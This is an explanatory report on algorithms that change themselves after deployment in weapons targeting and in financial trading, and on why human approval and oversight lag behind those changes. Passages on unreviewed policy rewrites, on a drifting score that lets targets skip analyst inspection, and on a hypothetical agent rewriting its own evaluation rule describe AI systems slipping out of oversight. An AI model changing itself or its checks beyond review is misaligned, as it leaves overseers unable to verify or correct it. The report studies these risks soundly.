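# Self-modifying algorithms in weapons and financial markets, and the problem of overseeing them

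## How an algorithm changes itself after it is put to use

An adaptive algorithm is a procedure whose later behaviour depends on data it has received in use. A self-modifying algorithm is an adaptive algorithm that lastingly changes its own parameters, rules, instructions or code. Engineers have built or proposed self-modifying algorithms for weapons, where they may help to find a target or aim at it, and for financial markets, where they may forecast a price or choose what to buy. In both fields, people normally test and approve a system before it goes into use. If the system then changes, their approval applies to an earlier version. How much that matters depends on what changed, how far, and whether anybody looked at the change before it took effect.

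When a self-modifying algorithm changes, the executable program usually stays the same, and what changes is something the program reads, such as a table of numbers or a page of written instructions. The program rarely overwrites its own machine code as it runs, though the term "self-modifying" can suggest this. A comparison of the program file before and after six months of use might therefore show no difference, even if the system had come to behave quite differently.

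### The update loop

The algorithm changes itself in a cycle. It acts, receives a measurement of the result (the feedback signal), uses that signal to compute a change to itself, applies the change, and acts again. In a market, the signal might be profit, or the gap between a forecast and the price that followed. For a weapon, it might be where a shell landed, or later confirmation that the vehicle in an image was a tank.

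*EvolveTrade* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trades a simulated portfolio of 15 large US stocks and cash, and repeatedly rewrites its own trading policy. The trader is an agent, which is software in which a large language model (a program that generates text) pursues a task through a series of actions. The model follows a written policy on which tools to use, how to check evidence and how to control risk. The agent trades under one policy for a set number of days while the software records each allocation, the agent's stated reasons and the returns that followed. A separate call to a language model then uses the old policy and these records to write a complete new policy for the next batch of days.

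Computing the change is the hard step because the feedback is ambiguous. Kim and colleagues point out that a loss may come from poor evidence-gathering or from a shock that nobody could have avoided, and a gain may be luck. They therefore feed the agent's reasons into the update along with its returns. This probably helps, although the reasons the model gives for a decision may not be what caused it.

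*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write software, separates proposing a change from adopting it, which the simple description of the cycle does not. The update mechanism produces a candidate, and the system either adopts it or keeps its existing configuration. A person or an automatic test may check the candidate first, or there may be no check at all. In EvolveTrade, the new policy text goes straight into the next batch of trading days, so every revision is an unreviewed change, meaning a lasting change that takes effect before any person has examined it. The survey notes that early adoption uses fresh feedback but may rest on thin evidence, while later adoption allows broader testing but delays any benefit.

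### One update in numbers

Take a forecaster with a single weight, w. It multiplies an input x (say, a measure of the recent price trend) by w to get a prediction ŷ, and afterwards it receives the true outcome y. A simple update rule, which engineers call the delta rule or least mean squares, is:

w becomes w + η(y − ŷ)x

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With w = 0.5 and x = 2, the prediction is 1.0. The outcome is 1.4, so the error is 0.4. With η = 0.1, the change is 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08, and w becomes 0.58. Given the same input again, the forecaster would predict 1.16 and miss by 0.24. Another update takes w to 0.628. Each round removes 40% of the remaining error, so w approaches 0.7, the value that gives the correct forecast.

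A person chose the learning rate, the measure of error and the form of the model, and may have chosen badly. With η = 0.6, the first update would carry w to 0.98 and the prediction to 1.96, a larger error than the one it was correcting, and the errors would keep growing. Bad feedback does damage even at a sensible learning rate. If a faulty data feed reported y as 3.0, a single update at η = 0.1 would move w from 0.5 to 0.9, because the formula doesn't distinguish a false reading from a real change in the world.

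*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces error-driven adjustment from the method of least squares, which Legendre published in 1805 and Gauss in 1809, to Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, an early neural network. The paper stresses that the early learning machines changed their behaviour but not the learning procedure their designers had given them.

### Four levels of change

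At the shallowest level, an algorithm changes its **stored state**. A trading program keeps a running estimate of how volatile a share has been today. A fire-control radar updates its estimate of an aircraft's position and speed as new echoes arrive. Both systems are adaptive because they respond to new data, but the procedure that turns data into action stays the same.

The worked example shows change at the level of **numerical parameters**. In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, studied a sample of firms that trade at high frequency on their own account. According to the AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, their price-forecasting models used hundreds or even thousands of inputs, and the firms regularly updated the weights on those inputs, which could change how an algorithm behaved. The actions that could follow a forecast did not change, because programmers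 had hard-coded them. These were essentially sending, amending or cancelling orders. The study covered only a few firms at one point in time, and practice has changed since. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a survey of 323 institutions, found that proprietary traders used AI to optimise trading strategies as well as to predict prices, though a firm can optimise a strategy offline without letting it change in use. A military counterpart would be a gun that learns from its misses how far ahead of a moving target to aim. It would still locate targets and shoot at them, and only a number in its aiming calculation would change.

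An algorithm can also change its **rules or model structure**. In a simple example from the AFM, a trading rule predicts a further price rise if the price has risen more than 1% over the past ten seconds. Raising the threshold to 2% would change a parameter, but replacing the price trend with another condition, such as an imbalance between buy and sell orders, would change the rule. Genetic programming, which creates trading rules by recombining and selecting candidate programs, makes this kind of change, as does EvolveTrade when it rewrites its policy. In a hypothetical military case, a drone's recognition software might add a new category of vehicle after repeated sightings, or drop a condition it used to require before classifying something as a target.

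**The program or the update procedure itself** is the deepest level an algorithm can change. EvolveTrade does not reach it because the language model, the tools and the instruction for revising the policy all stay fixed. A trading agent would reach it if it could also rewrite that instruction, for example to judge its policies by one day's profit instead of a month's. So would a drone that could lower the number of confirmed sightings it needs before it alters its own recogniser. Both cases are hypothetical. The theoretical limit is the Gödel Machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the machine can change any of its components, including the part that proposes changes, but only when it can prove that the change will raise its expected future reward. Such proofs are hardly available for a battlefield or a stock exchange, and practical systems rely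 on tests and scores instead.

The ordering roughly shows how much a change can affect, but not how easily a person can check it. Zhou and colleagues, who sort changes differently, put a language model's parameters deepest, below its tools and workflows, because a change there can influence more decisions and is harder to attribute or reverse. Anyone can see that 0.5 has become 0.58, and a person can at least read a rewritten policy in plain English, but a shift spread over billions of weights is harder to check.

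### What counts as a lasting change

Surveys of AI agents largely use persistence to distinguish self-modification from ordinary responsiveness. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires that an update arise from the agent's own experience and have a persistent effect on its policy, or how it chooses actions. Following a new instruction for one task does not qualify. Ren and colleagues likewise exclude the working state that an agent discards when a task ends, and count lasting changes to the model's parameters or to the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around it. *SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) says that an agent that resets after every task is by definition not evolving.

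This complicates the lowest of the four levels. A radar track that the system drops once the aircraft is gone is plainly temporary, but a note that an agent writes to long-term memory and consults the next week works much like a new instruction. These surveys treat such a note as a change to the agent.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) gives a more demanding definition. Once the agent starts, no person may intervene in its goals, actions, feedback or updates. It must learn from experience generated by its current version, its updates must outlast the episode, and the cycle must repeat. The agent must also choose its own goals, derive its own feedback or write its own updates. Jiang calls a loop without this last property a fixed loop. The one-weight forecaster could be at most a fixed loop, because a person supplied both its error measure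 and its update rule. For someone who has to approve a weapon or a trading program, though, the wider sense of self-modifying seems more useful, because the weight changes after approval no matter who wrote the update rule.

The surveys also disagree about whether a change has to be an improvement. Zhou and colleagues require improvement, with evidence from later tasks, while Jiang does not assume that performance rises from one cycle to the next. The looser reading again fits better, because oversight has to cover changes for the worse.

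A change in an algorithm does not always show up in its results. Jiang and colleagues had two agent frameworks repeat the same tasks and counted the tokens (small units of text) that each used. One framework's token use fell by about 68% as it reused what it had stored, while the other's barely fell. Their success rates were comparable, so a supervisor who watched only those rates could not have told which framework had changed how it worked. Gao and colleagues describe fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration and not yet the norm.

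### Acting without a person and changing without a person

Autonomy and adaptation are separate properties, but arguments about both weapons and markets tend to treat them as one. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. It can do this even if it is locked, meaning that its parameters and code stay fixed between releases. For example, a munition that circles an area and dives on any radar matching a stored list is autonomous, but its procedure does not change from one flight to the next. By contrast, a forecasting tool that adjusts its weights every night is adaptive, even if it only displays a number on a trader's screen and people make every decision.

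The two properties need different safeguards. A locked autonomous weapon's tested behaviour may not suit the place where a commander sends it. With the forecasting tool, somebody has to notice when its forecasts get worse, and a trader who relies on them may not. Systems with both properties are harder to supervise than systems with only one. The AFM's *AI in Capital Markets* (April 2026) says that self-learning models challenge traditional oversight most, particularly when firms give them more autonomy.

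### Retraining and post-deployment learning

Retraining can keep a system up to date without the system changing itself. People collect new data, rebuild the model and release it as a new version, and the system is locked between releases. In post-deployment learning, which writers on weapons law call "in situ learning", the system keeps learning while it is in use. Both methods can use the same formula. The forecaster's owners are retraining it if they run the update over last month's data, look at the new weight and install it on Monday. It is post-deployment learning if the program applies the update after every trade.

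Retraining produces a numbered version that a test report or a weapons review (a state's legal examination of a new weapon) can refer to. Post-deployment learning may not, and drones in a fleet that learn separately may each end up different because they have encountered different things. In practice the distinction can be unclear. The AFM found that trading firms regularly update their weights, but this does not show whether staff examined each new set before it went live. A firm could retrain automatically every night and install each numbered version without anyone reviewing it.

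### Why militaries and traders want adaptation

The patterns in data change over time, which statisticians call non-stationarity, so what an algorithm learned stops holding. Suppose the forecaster has settled at w = 0.7 and the true relation then shifts to 0.3. A locked version keeps predicting 1.4 when the outcome is 0.6. The adaptive version starts with the same error of 0.8 and, at the learning rate used above, reduces it to about 0.06 after five updates.

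Weather and seasons change data too, but in markets and wars other people also cause some of the change on purpose. When traders discover that a pattern predicts prices, they trade on it, which tends to remove the pattern. An army whose vehicles are attacked by image-guided drones will cover the vehicles, disguise them or jam the drones' link. Opponents can study a locked system because it stays the same. An adaptive system may keep pace with their changes, but an opponent who understands its update rule can try to feed it misleading data.

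How well an algorithm can adapt depends heavily on the feedback it gets, which differs between weapons and financial markets. Jiang compares learning agents by how many trials they can run in each cycle and how faithfully anyone can judge the results. Robots that handle physical objects rank low on both, though simulation raises both. Weapons are probably similar. A high-frequency trading program can compare thousands of forecasts with actual prices in a morning. A weapon may rarely fire, and smoke, distance or the enemy may prevent anyone from finding out what it hit.

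## Where learning enters autonomous weapons and artillery

A modern weapon can run several programs for separate jobs. One may pick out vehicles in a camera image while another tracks position, and others aim the gun or choose which gun should fire. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Weapons Systems* (Chakour, 2022), a survey for the US Department of Defense, covers research on AI in perception, guidance, path planning and electronic warfare, among other uses. Some of the software that such surveys count as AI involves no learning, and developers can lock the rest after training. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each program learns than whether the weapon does, since a drone could have a locked recogniser and an aiming program that keeps adjusting itself.

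### Recognising objects

A recognition model takes an image from a camera or radar and gives each kind of object on its list a score between 0 and 1. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, explains how developers produce such a model. They feed labelled examples through a neural network many times, and the training procedure searches for the parameters that best fit the labels. The finished model does well on images that resemble the examples, but one trained on vehicles in the open in summer will probably make mistakes on half-hidden vehicles in winter.

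Bono and Patel (2023), who worked on the Army's programme for delivering such models, give the example in *Pipeline as a Product* of a sensor that confuses a school bus with a tank, or fails to detect the tank at all. A person who checks every detection has a chance to reject the bus, but never gets to check the missed tank. Lowrance and colleagues propose that analysts look through samples of the raw imagery without any cue from the model, which uses up some of the time the model was supposed to save. If a recogniser changed for the worse, people would probably notice new false alarms long before new blind spots.

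A change could also reduce checking. Lowrance and colleagues expect a war between large armies to produce thousands of targets a day, too many for analysts to inspect one by one. They propose a controller that would let high-scoring detections skip the analysts' queue when the commander accepts more risk, though a person would still authorise every attack. The controller follows rules, so it can respond to conditions without learning.

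Suppose the network gives an object raw scores of 2 for "tank", 1 for "truck" and 0 for "tractor". A function called softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total, which here gives 67%, 24% and 9%. If a bad update raised the raw score for "tank" from 2 to 3, its share would rise to 84%. If objects above a hypothetical cut-off of 80% skip inspection, this one would now skip it, although nobody had changed the cut-off.

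In the War College proposal, people control the learning. Analysts label missed targets and false alarms, and developers add them to the training examples. A retrained model periodically replaces the recogniser, which is locked between releases.

### Navigation and gun-fired munitions

A navigation program estimates a weapon's position from satellite signals, motion readings or pictures of the ground. A guidance program uses that estimate to correct the course. The estimate changes constantly, but this is a change of stored state that ends with the flight. Learning happens earlier, for instance when developers train the part that matches a picture of the ground to a map. A wrong change to that part would shift the estimated position, and the weapon could arrive in the wrong place even if its recogniser worked perfectly.

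Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Army researchers eye AI and machine learning for navigation and guidance* reports a research call from the Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, which works on guns and ammunition for the US Army. The Center wants gun-fired munitions that can navigate without satellite signals, perhaps by comparing the terrain with a stored map or sighting the sun and stars. It also wants the munitions in a volley to share data, with a leader sending targeting information to the others so they can correct their courses in flight and attack different targets. The Center is so far only asking for ideas. Companies can submit white papers until March 2031, and the article mentions no demonstration.

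The Army had already gathered data for munitions that recognise targets themselves. *Precise, ‘smarter’ munitions would combine massive data with splash of intelligence* (Lopez, 2020) describes a two-week trial, without live fire, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Sensors on drones and ground stations recorded stationary and moving military vehicles by day and night, sometimes through smoke. Engineers wanted the recordings so they could choose between sensors and judge the detection software before any live-fire demonstration.

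Sharing data within a volley would make each munition adaptive without requiring any of them to learn. A shell is destroyed after one flight, so a lasting change to it would be of little use. Anything learned from the shot has to be stored elsewhere, such as in the gun's aiming computer or in the data engineers use to train the next model. Sharing data creates a separate risk, because one wrong message from the leader could misdirect all the other munitions.

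Asia Times relays a *South China Morning Post* report that a team in Beijing had repeatedly tested laser-guided shells that use AI. According to that report, the shells could hit a person-sized target from 16 kilometres away, more precisely than the team had expected. The team reportedly used different AI models for different parts of the course correction, so that even a slow chip inside the shell could do the calculations. Asia Times gives neither the number of shots nor the miss rate. Laser-guided shells ordinarily follow a laser spot that someone has placed on the target. If these did too, the AI would steer and a person would choose what to hit. The models drew on data from tests or earlier firings, and nothing in the account suggests that they changed in flight.

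### Aiming and choosing a weapon

Computers have calculated the flight of artillery shells since the 1940s, and most of that work needs no learning. In *Optimizing Armament Systems With Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, Tillinghast, Wright and Hohil (2019) describe a fire-control system that US mortar crews were already using. It calculates an adjustment to the aim from distance, wind, air pressure and propellant temperature. They suggest this might count as low-level AI, but the system applies a calculation that people gave it.

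They also describe an aiming sensor that comes closer to self-modification. The Weaponized Universal Lightweight Fire control system, or WULF, combines cheap sensors with a camera to work out where a weapon is pointing. More than 130 sources of error can affect the result, including small differences in how a chip sits on its circuit board. According to Tillinghast and colleagues, a learning algorithm lets the sensor "teach itself how to be more accurate based on the situation". They report that its error fell from about 3 mils to about 2. (A mil is a small angle, worth roughly one metre at a distance of one kilometre.)

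They do not say how they measured this, or whether the device keeps what it has learned when a soldier switches it off. If it keeps nothing, it is adaptive but not self-modifying. In 2019 the Army planned to field WULF in 2022, but that plan doesn't establish that it did so or that the fielded version still learned. The sensor only helps to point the weapon, and a person chooses the target. A lasting error in what the sensor learned could push every shot off in the same direction. A crew might soon notice this if it could see where its rounds landed, but might not if it was firing at something out of sight.

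Software can also choose the weapon. Another Army project in the 2019 article, the Flexible Fire Control System, uses detections of incoming threats and a database of the weapons connected to it to select a weapon, aim it and request a soldier's approval, all in less than a second. Tillinghast and colleagues note that there may be no time for approval, and suggest that commanders could instead authorize the system in advance to engage threats that enter an area of airspace, without approving each target.

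The Army has wanted similar help for longer-range weapons. *Army developing faster, improved data 'kill chain' for lethal and non-lethal fires* (Graham, 2023) reports on an Army panel about software that would match targets with artillery, rockets and other weapons at several levels of command. Lowrance and colleagues treat this matching as an optimisation problem with many targets and a limited supply of weapons. They note that commanders' staffs usually confirm by hand that a strike will not endanger friendly aircraft or troops, although existing software can check the plan against areas marked off beforehand. They attribute the manual checks to doubt that the software's information is up to date.

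None of the three papers reports that the matching software learns from the results of strikes. If it did, its recommendations would depend heavily on the feedback signal. A program that received credit only for destroyed targets might gradually come to recommend the most powerful weapon available, even near houses, or scarce missiles for minor vehicles. Each recommendation might look reasonable to the soldier approving it, because the fault would lie in the pattern across hundreds of them.

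### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the contest over radio and radar signals. Chakour distinguishes three tasks in the branch called cognitive electronic warfare: detecting and identifying an opponent's signals, interfering with them, and resisting the opponent's interference. A program for the first task estimates what sent the signals it receives. Programs for the other two choose a response, such as jamming a radar or moving a radio link to another frequency.

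A locked program can compare signals with a stored library, but it may not respond well to one the library lacks. Learning in use is more attractive in electronic warfare than in a shell because signals arrive continuously and an operator can often see quickly whether a radio link has recovered. A wrong change could make the program label a friendly or civilian radar as hostile, or jam its own side's communications. If another weapon relied on that label to choose its target, the consequences could be much worse than lost communications. The opponent also supplies many of the signals and could use them to corrupt the feedback the program learns from. Chakour reviews research and programmes in this field, but these alone do not show that any fielded jammer keeps learning.

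### Project Linchpin and the route to a new model

When opponents change their camouflage or equipment, a military has to produce a better recognition model and get it to the units that need it. The US Army launched Project Linchpin to do this, starting with intelligence sensors. Colonel Chris Anderson, one of the officers responsible, told the panel Graham reported on that the Army needed to deliver algorithms quickly and then keep retraining them through a feedback loop.

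First, people store and check data from the field, then label it, for example by marking which part of an image shows a vehicle and what kind it is. Developers train a model on the labelled data, and other staff test whether it does its job and meets its requirements. The Army releases the model to the systems that will use it only after these tests. In the plan Bono and Patel describe, soldiers could monitor the model's performance on a dashboard and report problems, and their reports would help improve the next version. The Army could also replace a model without rebuilding the software around it.

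This is retraining, though descriptions of military AI often say that "the system learns". European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025) similarly describes Project Maven, the Pentagon's earlier programme for analysing surveillance images, as a system in which the AI makes predictions, operators correct them, and accuracy improves over time. The corrections serve as labels. Such descriptions leave open whether anyone tests the retrained model before it goes back into use.

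Labelling the data takes a long time. Inside Defense reported that Anderson expected the Army to spend much of 2024 setting up Linchpin, which included gathering, curating and labelling data. Alan Shark of George Mason University told European Security & Defence that Army sensor data had often been scattered, unlabelled or "dirty", and that the service had too few skilled staff of its own.

Bradley Boyd, a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution who had no direct experience of Linchpin, said in the same article that an enemy would probably change how its vehicles appear to sensors, which would quickly make the Army's recognition data obsolete. He thought military networks could not deliver software updates to every device at the front without a delay. Together, these problems are the strongest practical argument for letting a weapon learn in the field, although better networks would shorten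 the delay without giving up testing before release. Testing models separately also has limits because, as Andrew Reddie of the University of California pointed out, joining them into one system can produce new failures.

In October 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reported that the Army planned to move Linchpin under Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new system for sharing battlefield data and running AI tools. The general in charge expected Linchpin's name to change but did not see the Army "walking away from that capability".

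NGC2 has moved from prototype towards wider use. Terrill (2026), in *Army’s new battlefield command system ready to scale*, describes a ten-day exercise in California in July 2026 with some 10,000 participants. Army officials called the system ready to scale, while the commander of the division that had tried the prototype called it "functional but not optimized". The Army asked for $904 million in research and development money for 2027. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032, but has no detailed schedule for which units will receive it when. Federal News Network's *Army’s Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (2026) reports that a separate Army initiative is developing a "model armory" to deliver AI tools to soldiers in the field.

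NGC2 may also bring retraining closer to the fighting. Heininger (2025), in *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, quotes Joe Welch, who oversees NGC2's acquisition, on the aim of letting developers and soldiers fine-tune models "at the edge". Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new data, and the edge means the equipment that units carry. Striveworks (2026), which supplies software for NGC2, says operators can retrain or adapt models in minutes instead of months, even without a network connection. This is a sales claim, and the company's announcement gives no measurements of how well the retrained models perform.

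Even if the claim is true, a person still decides to retrain the model, so it is not modifying itself. But retraining in a few minutes leaves little time for testing, and the soldier who does it may be the only person who looks at the model. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, still places validation between rapid retraining and redeployment in *Arize Ai*, its catalogue entry for a rival product.

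### Whether any fielded weapon learns in use

None of these public accounts describes a fielded weapon that changes its own targeting model in use. Of the systems on the weapon itself, WULF comes closest, but it learns how to point the weapon, and its fielding is uncertain. The NGC2 tools may change a targeting model in the field, but people start the process. According to a claim in Soldier Systems Daily, a system from Saab, the Swedish arms manufacturer, and NestAI, a software company, "continuously learns from operational data". That system is a sensor, not a weapon, and it is unclear whether its model updates itself or engineers use the data to retrain it.

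Practical constraints suggest that such weapons will be rare. Anderson told Heininger that AI at higher headquarters has almost unlimited storage and computing power, but "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story". A weapon at the front would need enough computing power to retrain itself, and it would rarely get reliable feedback to learn from.

Still, the lack of a public case is weak evidence that no such weapon exists. Armies keep much of this work secret. Federal News Network reports that the US Army gave companies classified scenarios when it asked them how AI might help in a war. Armies also have a particular reason to hide learning, because an opponent who knew of it could exploit it. A brief examination of a captured weapon wouldn't settle the matter, since a locked recogniser and a learning one can look the same until the learning one has changed. Companies, by contrast,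 have an incentive to advertise learning, and may describe ordinary retraining as continuous learning. Most of the published material is American, so it reveals even less about what other countries have fielded.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the plan for autonomous fires

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how the US armed forces choose targets. It neither announced the revision nor published the document, which is unclassified. Bloomberg News reviewed the document for an article that NDTV republished. According to the doctrine, humans initiate actions in current practice, but in future there will be "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine adds that the speed of future war and opponents' progress may require the armed forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. In 2022, Chakour had written that nobody intended to remove people from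 weapons with AI in the foreseeable future.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This is compatible with the doctrine's new chapter, because the official described present systems and the chapter concerns the future. The official's claim also depends on what "select" means. Heininger reports that in exercises with NGC2, AI models searched sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander then decided whether to order fire. By that account, the models did not choose what to attack, but they influenced which targets the commander considered, and a target they missed might not have come up.

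People have less control when they monitor an AI than when they must approve its actions, because an action the AI initiates may go ahead if the monitor is too busy or unsure to step in. A monitor therefore needs to know when the system tends to be wrong, and that knowledge would go out of date if the system changed itself. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but it does not supply them. A presidential memorandum separately gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons.

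On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, created Project Agincourt to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and other unmanned systems. National Law Review reports that Adam Telle, the acting secretary of the Army, issued guidance the next day on how the Army would carry this out. The guidance directs the Army to speed up work on several kinds of autonomous equipment and to field them by fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. The first item listed is "autonomous fires", "fires" being the military term for attacks with artillery, rockets and similar weapons.

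The summary does not define "autonomous fires." The phrase could cover an unmanned launcher that aims and shoots at a target a person has chosen, or a weapon that finds its own target. The guidance sets a goal for fielding and is not evidence that the Army has demonstrated either kind. The summary also does not mention weapons that learn in use.

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a later memo, dated 30 November, that Vincent obtained. The memo sets 7 January 2027 as the deadline for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 as the target for the command's initial operations. Vincent writes that a new command of this kind needs authorisation in law. But according to National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law, and only some of its proposed budget and purchasing powers may need new legislation.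 According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available.

The memo directs the command to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems to "operationalize adaptation". This probably means changing equipment and tactics quickly, though the wording would also cover software that changes in use. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with its own authority over operational testing, which shows whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. If Congress adopted that version, the command responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service quickly would also help judge whether they were ready.

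## Programs that evolve their own rules for market prediction

Researchers have decades of recorded market prices, so they can let programs write entire trading rules and test those rules on prices that weren't used to write them. The best-known method is genetic programming, which John Koza set out in 1992. A program can evolve a rule and then stop, which leaves a locked system, or it can keep evolving the rule while it trades.

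### How a program breeds a rule

People first choose the building blocks for the rules. Allen and Karjalainen (1999), in *Using genetic algorithms to find technical trading rules*, gave their program today's price; the average, highest and lowest prices over some number of past days; arithmetic; comparisons such as "greater than"; and logical terms such as "and" and "not". The program combined these at random into a starting population of 500 rules. It then scored each rule's fitness as the return the rule would have earned on past prices, after trading costs, minus the return from buying and holding the stock index.

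Next, the program picks two parent rules at random, with better odds for those that scored well. It replaces a piece of one parent with a piece of the other, an operation called crossover. Occasionally it inserts a new random piece instead, which is called mutation. It scores the new rule and substitutes it for an old one, usually one that scored poorly. In this study, each generation consisted of 500 such replacements, and a run lasted up to 50 generations.

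The program stores each rule as a tree. A simple rule is to hold the index if today's price is above its average over the past 50 days, and otherwise to stay out. Here is that rule before and after one mutation:

```
   Before               After

      >                   >
    /   \               /   \
price  average      price  maximum
          |                   |
         50                  30
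```

The mutation has replaced the right-hand branch with a randomly generated one. The new rule holds the index only if today's price is above its highest point in the past 30 days. Suppose the index is at 102, its 50-day average is 100 and its 30-day high is 105. The old rule signals "buy" and the new one signals "sell". This mutation changed the condition itself, whereas changing 50 to 20 would have changed only a parameter. Crossover could also have joined the two rules with an "and", so the program would buy only when both conditions held.

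### Evolved rules on the US stock index

Allen and Karjalainen used daily prices of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, from 1928 to 1995. Each run evolved rules on five years of prices and used the next two years to choose among them, so that rules that only fitted chance patterns in the first five years would tend to be dropped. They then tested the chosen rules on the remaining years up to 1995. To avoid relying on one convenient period, they used ten training periods, the first starting in 1929 and the last in 1974, with ten runs for each. The 100 runs produced 89 rules, because some runs found no rule worth saving.

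With a cost of 0.25% per purchase or sale, the rules earned on average about 2% a year less than buying and holding, and they did worse in nine of the ten test periods. When the researchers cut the cost to 0.1%, the rules still did worse in six. The price data left out dividends, which probably made the rules look better by comparison, since an investor who always holds the index collects more of them.

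The rules had some forecasting ability. In most test periods, the index did better on days when the rules called for holding it than on days when they called for staying out. For the best rules, this gap averaged 0.07 percentage points a day, but only 0.02 if the trade took place a day after the signal. Allen and Karjalainen concluded that the rules mostly exploited a well-known tendency of index returns to carry over from one day to the next. At the 0.25% cost, most of the rules behaved much like a kind of rule traders already used, which compares today's price with its average over the past 250 days.

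An earlier draft, *Using Genetic Algorithms to Find Technical Trading Rules* (Allen and Karjalainen, 1995), reached a more favourable result. It trained the rules only on 1963–69 and reported that they beat buying and holding after costs in the test that followed. The advantage disappeared when the rules were trained on ten periods. Neely (1999), in *Risk-adjusted, ex ante, optimal technical trading rules in equity markets*, adjusted the published rules' results for their lower risk, since they spent much of the time out of the market. This improved their relative performance, but not enough to show that they significantly beat the index.

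These results all come from rules that stopped evolving before they were tested, so the study can't show how a program that kept evolving would have performed. A rule trained on the early 1930s was applied unchanged to the next 60 years, which is a hard test in a market whose statistical behavior changes over time.

### Later evidence

Results in other markets have been mixed. Neely, Weller and Dittmar evolved rules for exchange rates on data from 1975–80 and found strong evidence of excess returns after costs in 1981–95. But *Intraday technical trading in the foreign exchange market* (1999) reports no evidence that evolved rules for trading within the day were profitable under realistic costs and trading hours. *GP-evolved Technical Trading Rules Can Outperform Buy and Hold* reports success with stocks, using monthly prices and a penalty for complicated rules, "at least if dividends are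 excluded". Excluding dividends favours rules that spend time out of the market.

Menoita and Silva (2025), in *Evolving Financial Trading Strategies with Vectorial Genetic Programming*, tested several versions of genetic programming on two US companies and a Portuguese index, using prices from 2015 to 2022. They evolved profitable rules, but their profit formula does not subtract trading costs, and Allen and Karjalainen's results had depended on those costs. Standard genetic programming was always among the worst versions. The better ones could work with the past 21 days of prices as a block instead of one number at a time. At first, some rules earned good fitness scores because they never traded and so never lost money. Menoita and Silva fixed this by giving inactive rules the worst possible score.

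*Evolve on the Host, Predict on the Edge* (Chang and Lyu, 2026) is the most relevant recent test of a program that keeps evolving. The program evolves a population of small neural networks instead of rule trees, and divides it into 40 groups, or islands. Each week it alters and combines networks, trains the new ones briefly, and scores them on the latest five weeks of data. The best network from each island then helps rank 50 stocks by expected return for each day of the following week. A simulated trader buys the ten highest-ranked stocks and bets against the ten lowest.

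Over 2022–24, the program earned 27.5% after estimated costs when its 40 networks voted, averaged over four sets of stocks. A conventional network retrained every month earned 14.8%, and buying and holding the stocks earned 7.9%. When the program relied only on the network with the best recent score, it earned 4.5%. That gap suggests the top scorer in any week owed much of its score to luck, which largely cancels out in a vote.

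The study compares an average of 40 evolved networks with single conventional ones, so part of the advantage may come from averaging rather than evolution. Chang and Lyu also chose the stocks from current members of the S&P 500 with at least 20 years of trading history, which leaves out companies that failed. In another test, with eight islands, a population that had been evolving since 2020 earned 26.5%, while one that started in 2022 earned 12.3%. This shows the value of starting evolution earlier, but the test did not compare a population that keeps changing with the same population frozen in 2022.

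In Chang and Lyu's pilot, one computer runs the search and sends the winning networks directly to a second, which uses them to make forecasts. The model's structure changes every week, and no one examines the new networks before the second computer starts using them.

### Re-weighting predictors as prices arrive

In the simplest form of online learning, people supply a fixed set of predictors, and the program adjusts only how much each one counts in the combined forecast. Chang and Lyu cite OneNet, a 2023 system that learns how to combine forecasting models whose structure stays fixed.

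Suppose one predictor expects yesterday's price movement to continue and another expects it to reverse, and each starts with a weight of 50%. After each day's price arrives, the program multiplies each weight by e^(−η × error), where η is the learning rate, and rescales the weights to total 100%. One day the first predictor misses by 1 percentage point and the second by 3. With η = 0.5, the weights move to 73% and 27%. With η = 0.05, they move only to 52.5% and 47.5%, and the first predictor would need ten such days to reach 73%.

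The fast version does better if the market has really changed but worse if the day's errors were noise, and daily returns are mostly noise. Analysts usually measure a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of its returns. A strategy with a respectable true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would still lose on about 47% of days. Yet five days in a row like the one above would make the fast version put more than 99% of its weight on one predictor.

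Chang and Lyu's results hint at this drawback. Two conventional networks that were updated slightly every day earned 11.3% and 11.7% on average, less than the one rebuilt from scratch each month. But the difference is not much larger than the uncertainty in those averages, and the networks differed in how they learned as well as how often.

Re-weighting is also easier to oversee than evolution. People can test every predictor in advance, and as long as the weights are positive and total 100%, the combined forecast stays between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. Genetic programming has no such limit, because it can produce a rule that nobody thought to test.

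### The best of a thousand worthless strategies

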